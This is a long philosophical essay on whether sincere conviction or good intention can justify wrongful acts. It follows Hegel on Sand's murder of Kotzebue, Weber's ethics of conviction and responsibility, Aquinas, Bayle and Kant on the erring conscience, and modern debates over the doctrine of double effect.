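Hegel orders the ways of presenting a wrong act as right by how much they let the agent decide. A hypocrite knows that his act is wrong and pretends otherwise. A follower of probabilism, a doctrine Pascal attacked, needs at least one good reason for thinking the act permissible, which can be the opinion of a single theologian whom all the others contradict. Hegel thinks this is a bad doctrine but gives it some credit because it still requires a reason from outside the agent, whereas relying on conviction alone does not.

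Hegel exaggerates when he says that at that point there is no longer any hypocrisy or immorality at all. A man who professes a conviction he does not hold is still a hypocrite, and a man who acts against his conviction still does wrong by Fries's rule. Hegel also moves too quickly from the claim that every act has a good side to the claim that every agent has a good intention. Feeding the poor may be a good side of a theft, but a thief who keeps the money for himself did not steal in order to feed them. Some crimes, like his, therefore fail the sincerity test.

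A weaker form of Hegel's argument still works against the sincerity test. For any kind of crime, someone could sincerely believe that it was good, and the act would then pass the test. The test also gives people a reason to deceive themselves, which Hegel describes as a stage beyond hypocrisy. A hypocrite who wanted a clear conscience could get one by coming to believe his own excuses, and his act would then pass too.

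### What the convinced person must grant to others

Another of Hegel's arguments in the section concerns other people's convictions, and it does not depend on how easy it is to find a good intention. If Sand's conviction made it right to kill Kotzebue, then the judges' conviction made it right to execute Sand. He could not complain that they had wronged him, as long as they were sincere. Hegel thinks this leaves the convinced person worse off, because the justice he once shared with his judges becomes only their opinion, imposed on him by force.

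A defender of conviction could accept that both sides act rightly, as two chess players can both play well. But Sand believed that Kotzebue really was a danger to Germany and that killing him really was right. He would hardly have been satisfied to hear that the killing was right for him and that it was equally right for the police to stop him. Defending Sand on the grounds of his conviction therefore means setting aside the content of that conviction.

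The other argument is about error. Most people who appeal to conviction admit that convictions can be mistaken. Hegel replies that they are inconsistent, because they treat conviction as the most sacred thing there is when they defend the agent, but treat a false conviction as a mere slip, like forgetting whether one had fresh or pickled cabbage for dinner yesterday. And if there is no truth for a conviction to match, it is hard to see why having one should matter so much.

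People respect conviction largely because they see it as an attempt to get something right. A woman who agonises for weeks over whether to report her brother to the police deserves respect because she thinks there is an answer and wants to find it. If her conviction made whatever she concluded right, she would have had no reason to agonise.

### "The end justifies the means"

Hegel discusses the maxim that the end justifies the means in the same section. He says it is trivial if taken literally. A means gets its point and worth from the end it serves, so a just end justifies it, as long as it really is only a means. For example, wanting a table justifies sawing the wood.

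People who say in earnest that the end justifies the means are claiming that one may commit a crime for a good end, or even has a duty to. But what they use as a means also has a worth of its own, as Kotzebue's life did apart from anything his death might do for Germany.

Hegel argues that the existing exceptions to "Thou shalt not kill" do not make room for another based on noble purpose. Soldiers and executioners may kill, and sometimes must, but these exceptions specify who may be killed and in what circumstances. He recognizes that the maxim is tempting because such exceptions can make the rule seem like a rough guide that a sufficiently noble purpose may override. No such exception covers a man like Sand, who relies on his own opinion about what would be better to justify an act already established as a crime.

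A utilitarian will rightly object that the end supposed to justify a killing need not be "simply subjective opinion", because the claim that it would save a hundred lives is true or false whatever anyone thinks. Hegel has not refuted the utilitarian here. But the objection does not support the sincerity test, since the verdict, as with Crispin's leather, would depend on the gains and losses and not on the killer's sincerity.

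Another difficulty is that a society may be wrong about what counts as a crime. A law can require people to hand over a runaway slave, and somebody has to be able to say that the law is wrong. Hegel leaves some room for this. According to Jennings (2010), in *The Dialectic of Conscience within Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, he lets people keep the right to form their own convictions, but not to put them beyond criticism. On her reading, conscience can reform existing institutions by appealing to the principles behind them, but it cannot criticize them radically. That limit would have ruled out Sand, but it might also rule out some people we now admire.

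### A standard of right or an excuse

De Wette could fairly object that most of this does not apply to him, because he never denied that the murder was wrong. Hegel's argument defeats conviction as a standard of right, since a standard that any sincere person automatically meets cannot distinguish right acts from wrong ones. The argument is much weaker against conviction as an excuse. Someone can hold that killing Kotzebue was wrong by a standard that does not depend on what Sand believed, and still ask how far Sand was to blame for not seeing it.

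Hegel also wants to reject the excuse. He quotes a joke from Pascal's fourth letter about the doctrine that people sin only when they know they are doing wrong. Pascal says that, on this doctrine, half-sinners who still have some love of virtue would all be damned, while hardened sinners who never think about virtue would have cheated the devil. The joke is a strong objection to excusing people who have stopped caring about right and wrong, but it doesn't apply to Sand, because he thought about right and wrong almost constantly.

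The remark about cabbage is more relevant. A mistake about whether to kill a man matters far more than a mistake about dinner, so people should take far more care to avoid it. Sand had every chance to ask himself whether a journalist's sarcasm deserved death, which weakens his excuse. But this objection would not apply to someone who had taken every care and still got it wrong.

Hegel's deeper reason is respect for adults as rational beings who can know good from evil. He thinks we insult them if we treat their crimes as something that merely happened to them, though he holds children and the uneducated less accountable. Sand would probably have agreed, as he never asked anyone to treat him as a confused boy. But even if adults in general can tell good from evil, a particular adult, with his upbringing and his teachers, may not have been able to on a particular occasion. Hegel dismisses how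 clearly a wrongdoer saw the wrong as one of the more trivial aspects of the matter, but it may be the most important one for deciding how much to blame him.

### Weber's two ethics

In January 1919, a century after Sand's crime, the sociologist Max Weber gave a lecture to students in Munich that he published as *Politics as a Vocation*. Germany had just lost a war, a revolution had overthrown the Bavarian monarchy, and many of the students had high hopes for politics. Weber distinguished an ethic of conviction, which means doing what is right and leaving the outcome to God, from an ethic of responsibility, which means answering for the foreseeable results of one's actions.

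Weber's example is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. Showing him convincingly that his action will strengthen the reactionaries and leave his own class worse off makes no impression on him. If things go badly, he blames the world, other people's stupidity or the God who made them that way. He feels responsible only for keeping the flame of pure conviction alight. Sand had used a similar image in his farewell letter, where he hoped to feed the flame of popular feeling. A student with an ethic of responsibility would at least have asked how Metternich, the Austrian minister who was looking for a reason to crush the fraternities, would use the murder of a playwright.

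Weber's ethic of conviction differs slightly from the sincerity test. A pacifist who refuses to fight even though he expects this to make things worse has an ethic of conviction, but he would fail the test. Sand would pass it because he cared about results, though he predicted them badly. Weber thought people often moved from one position to the other. He said that someone with an ethic of conviction should, to be consistent, reject every morally dangerous means, but he had watched people who preached love against violence call for one last act of violence to end all violence.

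Taking responsibility for consequences does not settle what is permissible either. Weber said that no ethic in the world can determine when, and how far, a good end justifies dangerous means. A zealot can also take full responsibility. An inquisitor may know exactly what the fire will do, accept that he must answer for it, and still light it. Weber asks politicians to face the results of their decisions, which would stop people like Sand more often than people like the inquisitor.

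Weber thought that the ethics of conviction and responsibility complement each other, and that only someone who has both is fit for politics. He denied that an ethic of conviction amounts to irresponsibility, or that an ethic of responsibility means having no convictions. He found it deeply moving when a mature person who truly feels responsible for the consequences eventually says, like Luther, that he can do no other. But Sand also believed that he could do no other, so saying it proves little. Weber knew this, and suspected that nine out of ten of the conviction politicians he met were windbags who did not feel the weight of what they were taking on.

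In February 1919 a young nationalist, Count Anton Arco-Valley, shot dead the Bavarian prime minister, Kurt Eisner. A court sentenced Arco to death, but the government spared him the next day, to the delight of many students. Weber told his students that Arco had behaved bravely in court and that he shared Arco's low opinion of Eisner, but that he would have had Arco shot.

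## Must people obey a conscience that is mistaken?

Karl Sand was convinced that he ought to kill Kotzebue. If people should always follow their conscience, it seems to follow that he should have killed him, even though the killing was wrong. Theologians had argued about such cases since the Middle Ages. They used the term "erring conscience" for a sincere but mistaken judgement that a wrong act is right or required. They asked whether such a conscience binds, so that people do wrong if they go against it, and whether it excuses, so that people who follow it are free of blame.

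### Aquinas on what binds and what excuses

Thomas Aquinas answers in *Summa Theologiae 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6* that a mistaken conscience always binds but only sometimes excuses.

Aquinas argues that a mistaken conscience binds because people can choose things only as their reason presents them, and reason can present a good thing as bad. A man who wrongly thinks he ought to commit fornication does something good if he abstains, but he believes it is bad, so his will is bad. Aquinas thought belief in Christ was necessary for salvation, yet he says that even this belief would be wrong for someone whose reason presented it as bad. Some theologians had limited the rule to trivial matters, such as a man who thinks he is forbidden to pick up a leaf. Aquinas rejected the limit because anyone who defies his conscience chooses what he takes to be evil, whatever the subject. Similarly, someone who mistakes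 a governor's order for the emperor's and ignores it shows contempt for the emperor.

Whether a mistaken conscience excuses someone depends on how they came to be mistaken. Aquinas holds that the men who killed the apostles had a bad will, even though they thought they were serving God. A mistake does not excuse people who wanted to stay ignorant or who neglected to learn what they ought to know. Like Abelard, Aquinas excuses a man who sleeps with another woman because he honestly mistakes her for his wife. He does not excuse a man who thinks it his duty to sleep with someone else's wife, because that man ought to know God's law. So Aquinas readily excuses mistakes about facts but is much stricter about moral ignorance. *The Coherence of Bayle's Theory of Toleration* (Solère, 2016) quotes another work in which Aquinas says that ignorance of the law does not excuse unless "perhaps" it is invincible.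 Ignorance is invincible if a person could not have overcome it with reasonable care.

Even an excused act is not a good one, since a good act of will must aim at something that both is good and seems good to the person. Cavaillé, in *The Notion of Erroneous Conscience in Pierre Bayle*, attributes to Aquinas the view that a will that follows mistaken reason is good, but Aquinas states that view as an objection and rejects it. The twentieth-century theologian Karl Rahner and others also cited Aquinas to support the claim that acts from a mistaken conscience can be morally good. Pidel (2025) disputes that reading in *Aquinas on the Limited Authority of Erroneous Conscience*.

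### Bayle and the persecution of the Huguenots

Four centuries later, the French Protestant philosopher Pierre Bayle used this doctrine to argue against religious persecution. He published *A Philosophical Commentary* in 1686 while in exile in Rotterdam, falsely presenting it as a translation of a book by an Englishman named John Fox.

Kilcullen and Kukathas describe the background in *Bayle & Religious Conflict*. The Edict of Nantes had given the Huguenots (French Calvinists) considerable religious freedom since 1598, but Louis XIV gradually took it away. In the 1680s his government lodged soldiers in Huguenot homes, where they looted, raped and beat their hosts, and many families converted. In October 1685 the king revoked the edict, saying that France was now entirely Catholic and no longer needed it. Bayle's brother Jacob died in prison the next month. The authorities had arrested him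 because one of Bayle's earlier books had angered them and they could not catch Bayle himself.

Defenders of the policy relied on a parable in Luke's gospel. A man prepares a feast, and when his guests refuse to come, he tells his servant to "compel" people to come in. Christian writers since Augustine had taken this as permission to convert people by force.

Bayle supposes for the sake of argument that God did command the true church to persecute the others. Every church believes it is the true one, so each would think the command was meant for it. Catholics and Calvinists would persecute each other, and both would persecute the Socinians, who denied the Trinity. The Socinians would persecute everyone else in turn. The true church would suffer along with the rest and might be destroyed. Bayle argues that God would have foreseen this and so cannot have given the command.

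The obvious reply is that God gave the command only to the true church, and that heretics who use force usurp its right. Many Protestants agreed with Catholics on this and differed only about which church was the true one. Calvin had said that Catholic persecution of Protestants was wrong because the Protestants were right.

Bayle argues that a mistaken conscience binds just as a correct one does. He imagines two men who each meet a different beggar, judge him to be a cheat, and conclude that it would be wrong to give him money. One gives money anyway, on a whim, and the other sends his beggar away with harsh words. Both beggars are in fact honest and in need. Bayle thinks the man who gave the money acted worse, because he defied what he took to be God's will. Handing over a coin has no moral value in itself, since a machine could do it. The man who refused was trying to obey God, and his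 only fault was judging too quickly.

So if God had commanded persecution, a Socinian who believed his own doctrine would sin more by doing nothing than by persecuting the orthodox. Bayle compares him to a servant who is told to kill all the wolves on his master's estate but mishears and kills the foxes. That servant would be less to blame than one who never bothered to go out.

A critic could still blame the Socinian for his false doctrine, and therefore for what he does because of it. Theologians generally allowed that people could be invincibly ignorant of facts, but not of God's law once it had been made known to them. Bayle extends the excuse to religious doctrines such as the Trinity, because human reason cannot settle them and careful, honest people disagree about them. Soldiers ordered to spare the women in a captured town obey their general even if some of those they spare are boys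 in women's clothes. In the same way, if God had commanded persecution, a heretic who had honestly done his best to find the truth would obey God by persecuting the true church. Bayle thinks this is absurd, so he concludes that God never gave such a command.

### The sincere persecutor

Bayle's defence of the mistaken conscience seems to protect the persecutors he was writing against. The soldiers' commanders and the bishops who encouraged them may have sincerely believed that God wanted them to use force. If so, and if people must obey a mistaken conscience, they were obliged to persecute the Huguenots.

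Bayle raises this objection himself and grants much of it. He says that people who sincerely believe they must wipe out other sects are obliged to follow that belief, and disobey God if they do not. But it does not follow that they are free of sin when they obey it. In a supplement published in 1688, he considers a stronger version of the objection, that his principles imply that sincere persecutors commit no sin by persecuting. He calls this the most embarrassing objection to his view.

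Solère argues that Bayle has a consistent answer, and that critics have missed it because they confuse two parts of the book. When Bayle says that a heretic could do a good deed by persecuting, he is still supposing that God commanded persecution. Once he drops that supposition, persecution is a bad act in itself, because it forces people to go against their own consciences. As Solère reconstructs it, Bayle's theory ranks acts by whether they are good in themselves and whether the agent's conscience approves of them:

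| Rank | The act in itself | The agent's conscience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Approves | A good act |
| 2 | Bad | Approves | A sin, but the least serious |
| 3 | Good | Disapproves | A more serious sin |
| 4 | Bad | Disapproves | The most serious sin |

A sincere persecutor follows a mistaken conscience. He would do something worse if he went against it and held back, but that does not make the persecution good or right.

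Bayle says in the supplement that the persecutor could have known better. To believe that God wants such violence, people have to go against "a thousand Ideas of Reason, and Equity, and Humanity" that they meet every day, so their mistake must come from carelessness or from passions such as hatred. Solère explains that Bayle allows invincible ignorance about the Trinity, which is a mystery, but not about persecution, which anyone can see is wrong by thinking it through.

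Bayle adds that even honestly mistaken persecutors would sin by becoming angry and cruel as they persecuted. If some persecutors were innocent, others would still have to argue them out of their error. He also allows rulers to stop persecutors by force, because a ruler's duty to protect subjects does not depend on the attacker's conscience. According to Solère, this force is not itself persecution, because it only prevents persecutors from acting and does not try to change their beliefs.

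John Kilcullen, whom Solère quotes and criticises, instead takes Bayle to hold that an act done from a mistaken conscience can be morally good even though it is wrong. Kilcullen and Kukathas say that if the mistake comes from negligence, Bayle places the sin in the negligence and not in the acts that follow. On this reading, a persecutor who had inquired honestly would be innocent and might even deserve praise. Bayle could only reply that such people are rare and that everyone else should try to persuade or restrain them.

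Bayle says outright that persecutors are not free of sin just because they follow their consciences, which supports Solère. But other passages fit Kilcullen's reading better. Bayle says that the man who insulted the honest beggar was at fault only for judging hastily, and that God judges people only by the state of their souls, regardless of whether that state leads them to use a sword. If so, the badness of the act adds nothing to the persecutor's guilt, and if his mistake was not his fault, he seems to be blameless. Solère accepts that Bayle treats invincible ignorance as an excuse, so the ranking alone cannot answer the embarrassing objection. The answer depends on the claim that nobody could be invincibly ignorant that persecution is wrong.

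That claim is hard to believe, and Bayle himself gives reasons to doubt it. He says that if the people of one town taught their children that God wanted them to kill everyone in the next town, the children would believe it and never give it up unless they had new teachers. Solère replies that new teachers could correct them, and that as adults they have a duty to re-examine what they have learned. But some of the children will never meet such a teacher. Solère also says that persecutors lose their excuse once someone shows them the arguments, which suggests that some of them had one until then. Cavaillé thinks the same example shows that any religious conscience can lose sight of natural morality, so that only the law can keep believers from persecuting one another.

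In the supplement, Bayle also says that the surest sign of solid reasons on both sides of a question is that learned, virtuous and pious people have examined it carefully and disagreed. By that standard there were solid reasons for persecution, since Augustine and Calvin had defended it. Bayle could reply that they were blinded by passion, but persecutors said the same about heretics.

### Can there be a duty to do wrong?

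Bayle insists that even murder is a lesser sin than disobeying a conscience that demands it, though he admits that this sounds repugnant. He still allows a magistrate to put the murderer to death. He was thinking of the zealots who had killed the French kings Henry III and Henry IV. He points out that denying the authority of a mistaken conscience would not have saved either king, because the priests who encourage such men tell them that their conscience is correct.

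On this view, a man with a mistaken conscience does wrong whether he obeys it or disobeys it, at least when the mistake is his own fault. Solère shows that the view was common in Bayle's time, and that both the Puritan Jeremiah Burroughs and the Jesuit Gabriel Vázquez taught it. Burroughs called this predicament a "miserable snare" and told people to be careful what they let into their consciences. The view may still be incoherent, since it is strange to say that someone has a duty to do what he must not do.

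Aquinas answers that a man whose mistake is his own fault can escape this dilemma by correcting his mistake. He compares him to someone who does good deeds only to be admired. That person does wrong whether he does his duty for show or neglects it, but he can escape by giving up his vanity. On this account, people have no duty to persecute, only a duty not to act against their conscience, which they can fulfil either by doing what it says or by changing their minds.

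However, people cannot correct a mistake they do not suspect. A persecutor with no doubts will take the advice to follow his conscience or correct it as advice to persecute. So the duty to correct his conscience matters mostly earlier, while he is still forming his opinions. Bayle counts this as an advantage of his view, because people who know that they will have to follow their conscience, and that following it will not clear them of blame, have a strong reason to examine it early.

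Separating the act from the agent may also help. Persecuting people is impermissible and leaving them alone is permissible, whatever the persecutor thinks. But if he leaves them alone while believing that God has ordered him to attack them, he shows that he is willing to defy God. His conscience "binds" him in the sense that he would deserve blame for ignoring it, but attacking them would still be impermissible. Kilcullen draws a similar distinction when he says that an act can be morally good and still wrong. This is consistent, though Solère calls it a contradiction. Ross likewise said, without contradicting himself, that paying a debt out of fear was right but not morally good. Solère may well be right, though, that Bayle never drew the distinction.

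Even with this distinction, Bayle's ranking has some unattractive results. Suppose a soldier believes that God wants him to beat a Huguenot family until they convert, but he hears a child crying, puts down his stick and leaves, ashamed of his weakness. Bayle has to say that he sins more seriously than a comrade with the same beliefs who goes on hitting them. Bayle imagines a very similar case, in which the devil accuses a man before God of failing to commit a murder that his conscience demanded. If the man pleads that he did not dare to stain his hands with blood, the devil can accuse him of lacking "holy Resolution". But Bayle's reason for the ranking was that people who go against their conscience show contempt for God, and the soldier shows none. He could not bear to hurt a child, and most people would think better of him for it.

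### Kant's inquisitor

Kant discussed a sincere persecutor in 1793, in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*. An inquisitor condemns a man to death for heresy, although the man is otherwise a good citizen. The inquisitor firmly believes that God allows or even requires this, perhaps because of the same verse about compelling people to come in. Kant asks whether he has followed a mistaken conscience or acted without any conscience at all, and argues that he has acted without one:

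1. It is certainly wrong to kill a man for his religious beliefs, unless God has specially commanded it.
2. The inquisitor cannot be certain that God has commanded it.
3. So he cannot be certain that the killing is not wrong.
4. People must not do anything unless they are certain that it is not wrong.
5. So the inquisitor must not kill the heretic, and if he does, he acts without conscience.

The reason for the second step is that any such command reached the inquisitor through documents that people wrote and interpreted. Even if he heard it directly, as Abraham heard the command to sacrifice his son, he might be mistaken about where it came from.

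The fourth step is Kant's rule of caution. People need not know whether every possible act is right or wrong, but they must be certain about the one they are going to do. In Kant's view, people use their understanding to judge whether an act is right, and their conscience to judge whether they have examined the matter carefully and are certain of the answer. This is why he says elsewhere that there is no such thing as an erring conscience. People may be wrong about whether an act is right, but he thinks they can tell whether they have honestly made sure. Kahn, in *Kant's Theory of Conscience*, notes that conscience plays little part in Kant's two most widely read books on ethics, which may be why this argument is not better known.

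Kant's argument has an advantage over Bayle's because it requires only that persecutors be capable of seeing that they might be wrong. Bayle's requires every persecutor to be capable of seeing that persecution is wrong, which is much harder. Kant's verdict also doesn't depend on whose religion is true. Abelard's does, since his reason for denying that the persecutors' intention was good was that they were mistaken about what pleased God. Kant's inquisitor acts without conscience even if he happens to be right about what God wants, because he risks killing a man wrongly.

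The rule also excludes probabilism, the doctrine Pascal attacked for letting people act on a single good reason. For Kant, the opinion that an act may well be right is never enough. *Between Faith and Judgement*, an article on Kant's idea of moral certainty, says he saw probabilism as the model of evil, or at least as an ideal tool for self-deception. It lets people quibble about what the moral law requires until they find a reason to do what they already wanted.

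The usual objection is that the rule forbids too much, since people are hardly ever certain that they are acting rightly. Bayle had made a similar point a century earlier, against opponents who said that feeling certain is no guarantee of being right. Bayle complains, in a passage that Cavaillé quotes, that their view would turn people into "so many Stocks or Statues", too afraid of damnation to do anything. Doing nothing may also break the rule. If a doctor is unsure whether it is wrong to give a dying patient a large dose of morphine, and equally unsure whether it is wrong to withhold it, the rule seems to forbid both.

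Kant can answer part of this, because his rule concerns whether an act is wrong, not how it will turn out. A surgeon cannot be sure that her patient will survive, but she can be sure that operating with his consent is permissible when the operation is his best chance. This answer covers most everyday risks, but it does not help the doctor with the morphine, whose doubt is about morality itself.

The rule is also hard to reconcile with Kant's own view that the state must execute murderers, because no court can be completely certain that the person it condemns is guilty. If the inquisitor must not kill because God might not have commanded it, it is not clear why a judge may kill when the witnesses might be lying. Kant could reply that the judge is certain that it is right to sentence people after a fair trial, even if some of them turn out to be innocent, but the inquisitor could offer a similar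 defense, since he held a trial too.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems: if an act is certainly wrong unless a special exception applies, people must not do it when they are unsure whether the exception applies. Under this rule, the inquisitor still acts wrongly, because he relies on a doubtful command to override a rule against killing. Sand does too, since stabbing a playwright is wrong unless he is so dangerous that nothing else will stop him, and Sand could not have been certain of that. The doctor may give the morphine or withhold it, since neither is certainly wrong. The judge's case remains difficult, because killing an innocent man is certainly wrong and the judge is unsure whether this man is guilty.

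However, the narrower rule works only on people who accept that the act would normally be wrong. An inquisitor who agreed with Aquinas that obstinate heretics deserve death would not think he was relying on an exception, and he might say that the real risk was letting the heretic go on corrupting other people's souls.

Kant would answer that the man has not examined closely enough how sure he is. Kant suggests that even the boldest preacher would tremble if he had to vouch for his doctrines before God, at the risk of losing everything he held dear. Perhaps most would, but Sand expected to die for his beliefs and thanked God for the chance to act on them.

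## Can an agent's intentions or beliefs change what is permissible?

Kant faulted his inquisitor for killing a man without being certain that it was permissible. He did not ask whether a difference in aims or beliefs could make an act permissible for one person but not for another who did the same thing to the same victims. Many people think it could. The best-known theory about aims is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm intentionally would not be.

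### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine grew out of a question about self-defence. Augustine had argued that private people who kill to save their own lives love themselves too much. Aquinas, in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, answers that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who kills an attacker may intend only to save his own life, not to cause the attacker's death.

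Aquinas adds that the act can still be unlawful, "though proceeding from a good intention", if the man uses more force than he needs. The man also may not intend to kill the attacker, even to save himself. Only people with public authority, such as soldiers, may intend to kill, and they must do it for the common good. Even they sin if they act from private hatred. This rule would condemn Karl Sand, who held no public office, whatever he hoped to do for Germany.

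Later Catholic writers turned the idea into a set of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a list that the theologian Joseph Mangan drew up in 1949. People may do something that they expect to have both a good and a bad effect if all of these are true:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. They intend the good effect and not the bad one.
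3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. They have a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Some defenders also require people to minimize the harm, even at some risk to themselves. In less strict versions, harming someone as a means is not always wrong but needs a stronger justification than causing the same harm as a side effect.

The standard example compares two bombers who each kill two hundred civilians and shorten the war by a month. The tactical bomber aims at a munitions factory and knows that the blast will kill people who live nearby. The terror bomber aims at the civilians themselves because he expects their deaths to break the enemy's will to fight. According to the doctrine of double effect, the tactical bomber acts permissibly if the factory is important enough, but the terror bomber acts wrongly. Many philosophers still defend this distinction,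 including Moschella (2023) in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

Most zealots, like the terror bomber, intend the harm they do, so the doctrine of double effect does not justify their acts, even if they regret the killing and their cause is just.

A zealot might try to redescribe what he intends. The inquisitor could say that he wants only to frighten the town, and that the heretic's death adds nothing to the fright. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. It also arises when someone pushes a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people further down the track. The man's body stops the trolley, and his death a few moments later plays no part in saving anyone. If the pusher may therefore say that he doesn't intend any harm, the doctrine is little better than the method Pascal mocked.

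Warren Quinn proposed a repair that depends on whether the agent harms the victims by deliberately involving them in something to further his purpose through their involvement. The pusher and the inquisitor do this, but the tactical bomber does not, since he would be just as pleased if the houses near the factory were empty. Quinn's version is probably the best available, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no solution has clearly succeeded.

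It also describes evidence that people's moral opinions affect what they count as intended. Joshua Knobe, a philosopher who runs experiments, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Suppose a man diverts a trolley to save a rare wildflower, knowing that it will kill a workman on the other track. Many would say that he meant to kill the workman, but would not say so of someone who diverted the trolley to save five people. If so, they may be using their moral judgment of the act to decide what the agent intended, when the doctrine requires them to use the agent's intention to judge the act.

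### Should the pilot look inward?

Mill disagrees with critics of the doctrine about intention, though they sometimes cite his footnote about the tyrant who saves his enemy from drowning in order to torture him. In that footnote, Mill says that no utilitarian would have disagreed with Davies if Davies had written "intention" instead of "motive".

Even so, the tyrant's case is poor evidence that intention matters in itself. The rescue is objectionable because torture will follow. If the tyrant dropped dead as soon as he had pulled his enemy onto the bank, it would be odd for the enemy to complain that the rescue had wronged him.

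Ross argued that people can't produce motives on demand, and some philosophers extend this argument to intentions. Nye, in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, illustrates it with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning that will make you ill for a day. The money depends only on the intention, so by morning you will have no reason to drink. Most people find that they can't form the intention, however much they want the money. If people can't form an intention to get a million dollars, they presumably can't form one because morality requires it.

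Nye doubts that this argument settles anything, because people who notice that they are about to act on a bad intention can often decide not to act. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, adds that people choose both their means and their ends because they see reasons for them. If that stops an end from being a real choice, it also stops the means from being one, and then nothing anyone does as a means could be wrong. Even if the argument succeeds, it does little to excuse an inquisitor, who can decline to light the fire whatever he intends.

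Thomson (1991) gives a better argument in *Self-Defense*. She imagines a pilot who has orders to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. When he asks whether he may do it, his advisers reply that he may if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children. "What a queer performance this would be!" she writes. She argues that to find out whether he may drop the bombs, the pilot should think about the factory, the hospital and the war rather than his own intentions.

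Thomson's other example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he believes is poison and plans to give it to her, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he is permitted to give it to her, since she needs it to live, although he is gravely at fault for doing so with that intention. Thomson concludes that neither intention nor fault affects permissibility. In her view, people think otherwise because they treat morality as a set of instructions for being a good person.

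Alfred is a less convincing example than the pilot, because he has a false belief as well as a bad intention. Judged by what he believed, he was poisoning his wife. Anyone who says he acted permissibly must already think permissibility depends on what was really in the bottle.

Defenders of double effect reply to the pilot example that people deciding what to do usually choose a whole plan, including what they hope to achieve and how. Under the doctrine, the pilot may plan to destroy the factory but not to kill the children, and he can apply this without introspection. Matthew Hanser compares acting to reasoning. We can criticise a bad inference even when its conclusion is true, and he thinks we likewise judge the step from a person's reasons to his act, as well as the act itself. Ralph Wedgwood makes the more modest claim that there is normally a stronger reason against an act if the agent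 intends its bad effect than if he only foresees it.

These replies remove some of the oddness. But if the same bombs will fall on the same town at the same moment under either plan, it is hard to see how the children benefit when the pilot adopts the better plan. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, criticizes the arguments from choice and from oddness but still concludes that intentions are irrelevant, because every attempt to explain why they should matter has failed.

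### What Scanlon thinks intentions do

If intentions are irrelevant, something else must explain why terror bombing seems so much worse. In his exchange with Dancy, Scanlon explains it by the rules of war. Deadly force is permissible only against a military target, and only if the attackers take care to spare civilians and the expected deaths are proportionate to the target's importance. A raid on the factory can meet these conditions whatever the pilot intends, but a raid on civilians alone can't, because frightening the public is not a military objective in this sense.

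According to Scanlon, people think intention affects permissibility because they confuse two uses of a moral principle. We can use a principle to decide what to do, or to criticise how someone else decided. We can fairly criticise the terror bomber for treating public terror as a justification for killing, but that is a mistake in his reasoning. On Scanlon's view, the raid was wrong because it had no justification, and it would have been just as wrong if the bomber had never considered whether it had one.

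In his later book *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon gives intentions a larger role. Lillehammer reports that, for Scanlon, intentions affect an act's meaning, which is the significance of someone's willingness to do it for the reason they do. A mafioso who pays for his dinner one evening only to show off acts permissibly, but the restaurant owner would be foolish to take the payment as a sign of respect.

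Intentions can also affect permissibility indirectly. They help predict what a person will do next, which is why the tyrant's intentions matter so much. Other people may also rely on them. Suppose a man visits his rich aunt and asks tenderly about her health, but cares only about her will. If she would never have been so generous had she known, he is wronging her, but the wrong is basically deception.

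Lillehammer objects that some acts are wrong simply because of their aim. Suppose an acquaintance tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges of a talent contest turned away from your performance in disgust and threw you out in the first round. The story is true and would have come out anyway, but he tells it only to humiliate you. Scanlon could say that the acquaintance is taking advantage of your weakness or making you worse off, but Lillehammer thinks "he was humiliating her" fully explains the wrong.

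This is a good case for the view that a bad aim can make an act wrong, but it doesn't show that a zealot's good intentions make harm permissible. Telling the story to teach you modesty would hardly be fine just because the teller meant well.

Lillehammer also complains that Scanlon misstates the doctrine he is attacking, and Wołk makes a similar complaint. Scanlon describes an absolute version in which intention alone decides whether an act is permissible, but in the traditional version a good intention is only one of four conditions.

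### Double effect without the agent's actual intention

Some defenders accept much of Thomson's criticism and revise the doctrine. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that she and other critics have misunderstood the role of intention in it. On his view, permissibility depends on the type of act, not on the particular person performing it. Bombing the factory is permissible if there is an adequate justification on which a good person could act without intending to harm the innocent. A sadist who volunteers for the raid because he wants to kill the neighbours therefore does something permissible, even though he is a horrible person.

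Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, objects that if a possible good intention makes an act permissible, then a possible bad intention should make it impermissible. Since people could do almost anything with either intention, almost every act would be both permissible and impermissible, which is a contradiction. But there seems to be a good reason to treat good and bad intentions differently, because an act needs only one adequate justification. Paying a debt is permissible because the money is owed, even though somebody could also pay it to lure the creditor into a trap.

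FitzPatrick's version gives the zealot even less support than the traditional one. In his version, whether there is an adequate justification for burning a heretic does not depend on whether the agent is a sincere inquisitor, a corrupt one or a passer-by.

Nye goes further and holds that intention has no bearing on permissibility. He thinks the usual doctrine shows an unhealthy concern with one's own purity. In his example, you can save either five drowning swimmers or your rival, who is drowning somewhere else, and you are going to save the five. A group of mind-readers promises to rescue a child as well, but only if you save the five partly so that your rival will die. If you could choose your intentions, it would be monstrous to refuse, because your rival will drown either way and you would be giving up the child's rescue only to keep your own motives pure.

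Nye still rejects the maxim that the end justifies the means. He proposes that if an act benefits some people at the expense of others, those benefits count for much less in its favour. Saving five swimmers instead of one is permissible because the lone swimmer's death does nothing for the five. Pushing the large man in front of the trolley is wrong because it kills him, and saving five people is a weak defence because they would survive only through his being crushed. Nye compares this to a promise made under threat. The threat isn't a reason to break the promise, but it removes most of the promise's force.

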